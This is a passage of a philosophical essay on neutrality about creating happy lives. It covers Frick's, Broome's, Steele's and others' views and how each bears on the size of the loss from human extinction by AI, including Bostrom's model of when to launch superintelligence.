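In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Mozaffar Qizilbash defends a different version of parity, as a rough kind of equality. If an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal are roughly equal, a slightly better French meal needn't be better than the Italian one, but a much better French meal would be. Similarly, on his view, adding someone whose life is merely satisfactory is on a par with adding nobody, but adding someone with a flourishing life makes the world better. Qizilbash agrees with Rabinowicz that the neutrality intuition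 doesn't rule out greed. He also tentatively suggests that an addition on a par with no addition can't justify a significant sacrifice of other values, which would make greed less of a problem.

This view is more plausible than neutrality about every happy life, largely because it allows that creating some happy people makes the world better. On Qizilbash's main version, that includes Michael, whose life is surely flourishing. Broome objected that this makes the neutral range too narrow. Qizilbash replies that a wide variety of lives might count as merely satisfactory, and that we could also change the view so that the range has no upper limit. But with that change, even a large improvement in the added person's life may not affect how adding them compares with adding nobody, and the analogy with the two meals no longer holds.

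### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Johann Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, tries to explain the asymmetry itself. He blames the difficulties on the assumption that wellbeing is something to promote, as if our task were to create as much of it as we can. He thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existing. Like Narveson, he compares this to promising.

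Narveson explained the duty not to have a miserable child in much the same way, but Frick's account deals better with choices between different possible children. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he says that the value of wellbeing is conditional on *someone's* existing, but not on who. He compares (5, 3, Ω) with (5, Ω, 5). The second world is better, although the person at 3 and the person at 5 who replaces them are different people. Frick can therefore say that if we are going to create somebody, we should create the person who would be better off. Beckstead points out that a view on which new people's happiness counts for nothing can't explain this.

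Frick rejects the principle that neutrality mustn't be greedy, and favours parity. His account makes greediness less surprising, because once the second person exists, their wellbeing matters as much as anyone's. So C is better than B, and adding such a person is quite unlike adding nothing. He also argues that the asymmetry doesn't commit us to opposing procreation. It would help to add the idea that the good in a life only weakens the reasons against creating it, which Aaron compared to a shock absorber. If this applies to a life's possible outcomes as well as its parts, a 99% chance of happiness could make a 1% chance of misery acceptable.

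But Frick has to give up the natural thought that if something is worth having, we have some reason to bring it about. Those who agree with Carlsmith about Michael will want to keep that thought, and for them the comparison with promises fails, as McMahan argued about Kavka's similar analogy. Frick aims to show that people who already find the asymmetry plausible can hold it without absurdity, and he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against those who reject it.

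### Three options, or two choices

Plant questions whether cases like Greaves's are possible. They require three options: no child, a child at level 5, and the same child at level 100. Plant doubts that we could benefit a child who may never exist without changing which child it is. Suppose you consider saving money for a future nephew. If telling your sister leads her to conceive at a different time, a different child will be born. If the nephew will exist whatever you do, "no child" isn't one of your options. Plant would treat the case as two choices. We first decide whether to create the child, for whom existing and not existing are incomparable. If the child will exist, we then decide whether to benefit them, and of course we should.

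His approach also applies to worlds A, B and C. The first person can foresee that if they create the second, they will have to share and end up at 4 instead of 6. Plant agrees that people who expect to redistribute afterwards should avoid creating the newcomers in such cases.

I doubt that we can always divide the choice in this way. A commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that a couple with a fertilised egg might choose between a safe implantation procedure, a cheaper but riskier one, and not implanting the egg at all. Wilbur's machine is an even clearer case. One of his forms could cover both whether to create Carlsmith and, if so, whether to put money in the bank for him, and a single signature would settle both questions. The case is strange but not contradictory, which is enough for Greaves's argument. Plant's approach also gives up the half of the asymmetry about miserable children,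 a consequence he was inclined to accept.

Others accept that there are three options but let the ranking depend on what else is available. Broome noticed in 1996 that our intuitions work like this. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child at level 1, or the same child at level 2. They shouldn't choose the child at level 1, but it doesn't matter which of the other two options they choose. If the child at level 2 weren't possible, having the child at level 1 would be fine.

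The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a two-stage procedure that gives this result. We first pick the best option for each possible population. The people who already exist then choose among the winners, giving less weight to the wellbeing of newcomers than to their own. In Broome's example, B and C contain the same two people, so they are compared at the first stage, and C wins. At the second stage, the first person chooses A over C if the newcomer's wellbeing counts for less than half as much as their own.

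Broome objected that the procedure can depend on who the newcomer is. Suppose the person at level 1 in world B were someone other than the person at level 4 in world C. The two worlds would then have different populations, so C would no longer eliminate B at the first stage. If newcomers count for nothing at the second stage, B would tie with A, though only the newcomer's identity has changed. We could compare populations by size instead, but Broome doubted that Dasgupta could justify this. Dasgupta favoured existing people because they form a community, and a population's size doesn't make it one.

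Teruji Thomas has developed several complete theories of the asymmetry that also cover choices under uncertainty. He starts by noting that "ought to choose x over y" may not be transitive. In Broome's example, we might think that we ought to choose A over C and C over B, but not A over B. A theory then needs a rule for picking from the whole set of options. According to St Jules, one method Thomas discusses comes from voting theory, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

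Theories of this kind give up the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that how two options compare doesn't depend on whether a third is available. This is a serious drawback in a theory of how good worlds are, because it is strange to think that B is worse than A only because C was also possible. It is much less strange in a theory of what someone may do, because leaving a child at level 1 is easier to justify when nothing better was possible for that child. Frick, who derives the goodness of outcomes from our reasons, also rejects a version of the principle. Neutrality about reasons, the version Carlsmith attacks, is probably easier to hold consistently than neutrality about the value of the world.

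### The price of rejecting neutrality

Broome's alternative, a single neutral level, also has problems, because we have to decide where that level is. In 1996 he thought any answer would conflict badly with intuition. If the level is below that of a very good life, existing people should sometimes make sacrifices just so that more people with good lives will exist. If it is above that of a modestly good life, they should sometimes make sacrifices to *prevent* people with modestly good lives from existing.

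Suppose that a life above level 0 is worth living for the person who lives it, and that we set the neutral level at 5. Thirty people at level 4 have lives worth living, but each counts as −1, for a total of −30. One person with a wretched life at level −20 counts as −25. Adding the wretched person would then be better than adding the thirty others. Philosophers call this the *sadistic conclusion*.

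We can avoid it by setting the neutral level at 0, which gives us the total view. But the total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total wellbeing of one trillion. A population of 1.1 trillion people at level 1 has a total of 1.1 trillion, so it is better on the total view.

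On the total view, world B is better than world A and world C is better than B, so C is better than A. By repeating such steps, we can conclude that an enormous population with very low wellbeing is better than A. Broome's argument is a version of one that Parfit used to raise this problem. The incommensurate reading of neutrality blocks the first step, because on that reading B is not at least as good as A.

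Some people don't find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. Plant says it doesn't bother him in so far as he is drawn to the total view, and another commenter thought that lives barely worth living must be fairly decent, since they are worth living. Beckstead argues that ignoring the interests of new people does less to avoid the conclusion than it seems to. It would stop us from making great sacrifices now to create a vast population with poor lives. But it gives us no way to rank a distant future with excellent lives against one with a vast population and poor lives, because everyone in both is a new person.

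Carlsmith doesn't discuss the Repugnant Conclusion in the essay. His claim about Michael doesn't commit him to it, because he can have a reason to create each person who would love being alive even if such reasons don't simply add up. But he would presumably also have some reason to create each of the 1.1 trillion people at level 1, and he doesn't say how to weigh those small reasons against ten billion large ones.

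## What each view implies about the loss from human extinction by AI

In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, Carlsmith says that strong reasons to create people would raise further questions about procreation, population growth and human extinction, and that he isn't trying to settle them. The size of the loss from extinction depends heavily on whether he is right about Michael.

### The size of the loss

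About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and on average they have roughly 40 years left. If AI killed them all now, they would lose about 330 billion years of life in total. Suppose that humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, with 10 billion people alive at any one time. Those people would have lived a total of 10 quadrillion years, about 30,000 times what the victims would lose. If their lives would have been good, then on the total view almost all of the loss from extinction is the loss of those future lives. Someone who gives no weight to new people's happiness would count only the 330 billion years lost by people alive today.

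A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, but other assumptions give very different totals for the lives at stake. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* gives figures from 8 billion lives, counting only people alive today, to well over 10^46, an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes digital people.

The choice of view matters most when the risk is small. Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), describes a choice between saving a million people today and reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million. With the figures above, the reduction saves 8,200 of today's people in expectation, so someone who counts only them should save the million. On the total view, which also counts future people, the reduction is worth 10 billion years of life in expectation and saving the million is worth 40 million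 years, so we should reduce the risk and let the million die.

### From happy people to longtermism

Rejecting neutrality isn't enough to establish *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

Carlsmith leaves open how much new people's wellbeing counts relative to that of people who already exist. Even if it counted for only 5% as much, the future would still outweigh the present about 1,500 times over. But someone might agree with Carlsmith about Michael and still reject any fixed discount, because they think no number of future lives could outweigh the claims of existing people. They might, for example, put relieving a stranger's migraine before creating a whole virtual world of happy people.

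The size of the loss also matters to what we should do only if someone can make AI safer. Preventing extinction now achieves less if something else is likely to cause it later. Suppose humanity survives AI but then faces a 10% chance of extinction every century. It would last about a thousand years on average, and the future would contain 10 trillion years of life, only 30 times as many as present people stand to lose.

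Finally, the future has to be good on balance. Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that humanity's survival is good needs to know *how* good before deciding what priority to give it. Giving up neutrality can leave much of this open. Broome, for example, doesn't claim to know where his single neutral level is. The absence of future people would make the world better if most of them would live below that level, though Broome is inclined to think it would make the world worse.

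In a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that it is good to make happy people, and concludes that we should try to ensure that future civilisation is big. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future*, one of his arguments concerns policies that replace one set of future people with a different and somewhat happier set. We think such a policy improves the future, so he infers that adding happier people is good. That inference is too quick, because Frick can agree that the happier set is better *if somebody is going to exist* and still see no reason to make sure that somebody does. MacAskill's final argument, which he takes from Broome, is stronger. It rests on the problem of having more than one neutral level.

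Magnus Vinding, in *Critique of MacAskill's Is It Good to Make Happy People*, objects that the chapter doesn't address whether happiness can ever outweigh extreme suffering. Suppose that 1% of the 10 quadrillion years, or 100 trillion years, would be wretched. That is about 300 times the total years that people alive today have left. The future is still very good if the other 99% can outweigh this misery, but if nothing can, it is bad however many happy people it contains.

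Whether a civilisation's happy lives make up for its wretched ones is a harder question than whether Michael's joys make up for his cancer. Michael looks back and is grateful, but in a civilisation the people who suffer most may not be the people who are happy. The golden rule gives Carlsmith a reason to create Michael and presumably a reason not to create someone whose life would be wretched. It doesn't settle what he should do when creating happy lives also means creating wretched ones.

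Vinding also describes theories in which happiness is just the absence of craving and frustration, so untroubled contentment is at least as good as intense pleasure. On these theories, creating a happy person adds nothing good in itself, though their life may be valuable for what it does for others. Few people who share Carlsmith's feelings about his own life will find these theories plausible, but MacAskill's case for a big future depends on their being false.

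### Why extinction matters to people who are neutral

Someone who is neutral about creating new people still has a very strong reason to prevent extinction, because everyone alive would die. In a 2021 report, cited by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2070 at more than 10%. An *existential catastrophe* destroys humanity's long-term potential, so the term also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Even if extinction made up only a tenth of a 10% risk, the chance of everyone dying would be 1%, and the expected death toll would be 82 million of the people alive today.

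Someone who is neutral about adding people can still care how future people live. MacAskill notes that such a person might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. Relative to extinction, they could therefore worry more than a supporter of the total view does about AI leaving humanity alive but miserable.

Broome observed that many people who feel neutral about adding a person still think extinction would be very bad, and not only because of the deaths. They may be inconsistent, but Frick offers another explanation in *On the survival of humanity*. He rejects the argument that extinction is bad because it prevents more happy lives, and holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Similarly, we can want tigers to survive without thinking that each extra tiger improves the world.

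This explains the intuition well but leaves open how much survival is worth. If the value belongs to humanity rather than to its members, it needn't grow with the number of people, so we can't convert it into years of life and compare it with the 330 billion. Frick could agree with a longtermist that extinction would be a disaster beyond the deaths and still refuse to sacrifice a million people for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk.

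### The dispute between Setiya and Chappell

In his review of MacAskill's book, Setiya uses Parfit's comparison of world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thinks many people see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. If we count only the years that existing people lose, those people are right, because the first 99% of deaths take away about 325 billion years of life and the last 1% about 3.3 billion. If the survivors would have rebuilt civilisation and we count the life lived over the following million years, the last 1% of deaths matters about 30,000 times as much as all the others.

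Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, small risks of extinction don't swamp our other moral concerns. His reply to people who feel as Carlsmith does about Wilbur, in a passage City Journal quotes, is that we should welcome a person once they are born but needn't have regarded creating them as an improvement beforehand.

In *Puzzles for everyone*, Richard Yetter Chappell replies that Setiya dismisses the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion without mentioning neutrality's drawbacks. According to Chappell, neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for existing people could more than make up for there being no people after them. He suggests that readers who find this trade appealing imagine Cleopatra having made it two thousand years ago. Like Beckstead, he thinks neutrality doesn't fully avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

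The party example is strongest against the view that new people's happiness has no weight at all. If adding happy people is instead incommensurate with adding nobody, the party followed by extinction is probably neither better nor worse than a long future without the party. That result is still uncomfortable, but it is less absurd than saying that the party followed by extinction is better.

A commenter on Chappell's post objected that imagining Cleopatra's choice adds a sense of deprivation, because we picture ourselves losing lives we already have. The commenter also noted that much of what we do, such as planting trees or contributing to science, makes sense partly because we expect civilisation to continue. Existing people therefore have reasons to prevent extinction, and neutrality favours an empty future only if nobody alive wants humanity to go on. These replies help defend neutrality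 in the real world, but not in the case of the utopia and the rock. Chappell asks which of those is better in itself, and a believer in neutrality has to say that neither is.

Chappell also compares populations with single lives. If adding happy people is neutral, he asks, why isn't adding happy years to a life neutral too? If extra years were neutral, an early death would be harmless. This analogy is weaker than his other arguments, because a person who dies early exists and misses the later years. It works better against the hope that neutrality will solve the puzzles about trading quantity against quality. The same trade-off arises within a single life, between a century in utopia and an immensely long life of barely pleasant moments, and neutrality about creating people doesn't help us choose between them.

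### Steele on greedy neutrality

Katie Steele argues in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) that neutrality will disappoint people who adopt it to escape longtermism, because it is greedy. In Broome's example, one new life cancelled the loss of twenty years. If we compare populations of the same size by total wellbeing, enough new lives can cancel any loss to existing people, even if those lives are only just inside the neutral range.

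On Steele's argument, neutrality implies only that the outcome of the sacrifice is not worse. This is weaker than the longtermist view that we *should* make the sacrifice if the gain is large enough, but it still undermines Setiya's hope that neutrality will let us leave the number of future people out of our reasoning.

Steele is more troubled by the opposite effect, in which new lives cancel gains. Suppose extinction leaves one person at level 3, while peace would raise that person to 10 and allow a second person to exist at 8. By Rabinowicz's method, a standard of 5 gives peace a score of 8 and extinction −2, while a standard of 20 gives peace −22 and extinction −17. If the neutral range has no upper limit, both standards are permissible, so peace isn't better than extinction, even though it is much better for the person who exists either way and gives the other an excellent life.

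An upper limit like Qizilbash's would avoid this, but only by counting some future people as making the world better. In an abstract published by the Institute for Futures Studies, Steele concludes that "there is no easy escape". She recommends challenging longtermists on their empirical claims instead, especially the claim that ordinary choices affect the far future.

### If AIs took our place

The AIs that killed us might go on to have good lives. Nobody knows whether AIs can have wellbeing, but if they can, the views differ on whether those lives could make up for the loss. On the total view, it doesn't matter whose wellbeing it is, so ten quadrillion years of AI lives as good as ours would fully replace the lost human future. Slightly more years would also make up for the 330 billion years taken from the victims.

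Someone who gives no weight to the happiness of new beings can say that the AIs' happiness does nothing to offset the killing. Someone who thinks that adding happy beings is incommensurate with adding none can't say this. If new lives can offset any loss to existing people, enough happy AIs could offset the deaths of all of us, and the outcome would not be worse than our survival. Whether neutrality rules out replacing humanity therefore depends on which version of it someone holds.

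On Frick's view, the loss would depend on what we value in humanity. AIs might be able to continue our science and art, but they would not be the same species. None of these views about value implies that killing people to replace them would be permissible, since people may have rights that no amount of good can override.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how much risk from AI would be worth taking if we counted only the interests of existing people. He assumes that superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than we are, could cure ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Remaining life expectancy is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, compared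 with 40 years if nobody ever launches it. Launching raises life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, while safety work reduces the risk from AI by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays that maximise the life expectancy of people alive today:

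| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For someone who cares only about the life expectancy of existing people, the best time to launch is when another year of waiting would lose as much life expectancy to ordinary deaths as another year of safety work would save. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the extinction risk falls, this happens when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, that is 0.0243/0.130, so this person would accept about a 19% chance of extinction.

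The constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is, at least at first. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million, or about 0.76% of the population. At that rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%, so launch would wait until the risk had fallen to that level. The threshold would rise as today's population aged, but the basic model still favours launching too soon.

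On the total view, by contrast, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by as little as a thousandth of a percentage point and didn't increase other dangers. Even if each of the 62 million people who die in a year would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, the delay would lose 87 billion years of life, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10 quadrillion at stake. Bostrom himself showed in work published in 2003 that very long delays could be best from this impersonal perspective.

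Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's 2026 paper amounts to a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis, which leaves out digital minds and future generations, doesn't by itself support any policy. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment. He also recognises that existing people may care about future generations for their own sake, a concern that counting years of life doesn't capture. Neutrality doesn't require anyone to ignore such concerns, so Setiya or Frick could reject the 97% figure without counting the happiness of any extra people.

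Shulman and Thornley also begin with present people, but ask how much governments should spend on preventing catastrophes. They propose a ten-year United States programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They estimate that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

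The weakest point is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend as a conservative assumption rather than derive from evidence about each measure. But even counting only living Americans, the programme would pay for itself with a reduction of about 0.08 points, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. Their conclusion is also compatible with Bostrom's, because someone willing to accept a considerable risk for a longer life still has good reason to pay to reduce that risk.

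Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should impose extreme costs on their citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce risk almost as much as longtermist policy would. The main exception is spending that does little for people alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. Someone who counts only the years that existing people stand to lose has little reason to pay for a refuge. Frick's view provides a reason because a refuge might save humanity. Carlsmith's view also provides one if the survivors' descendants would love being alive as Michael would.
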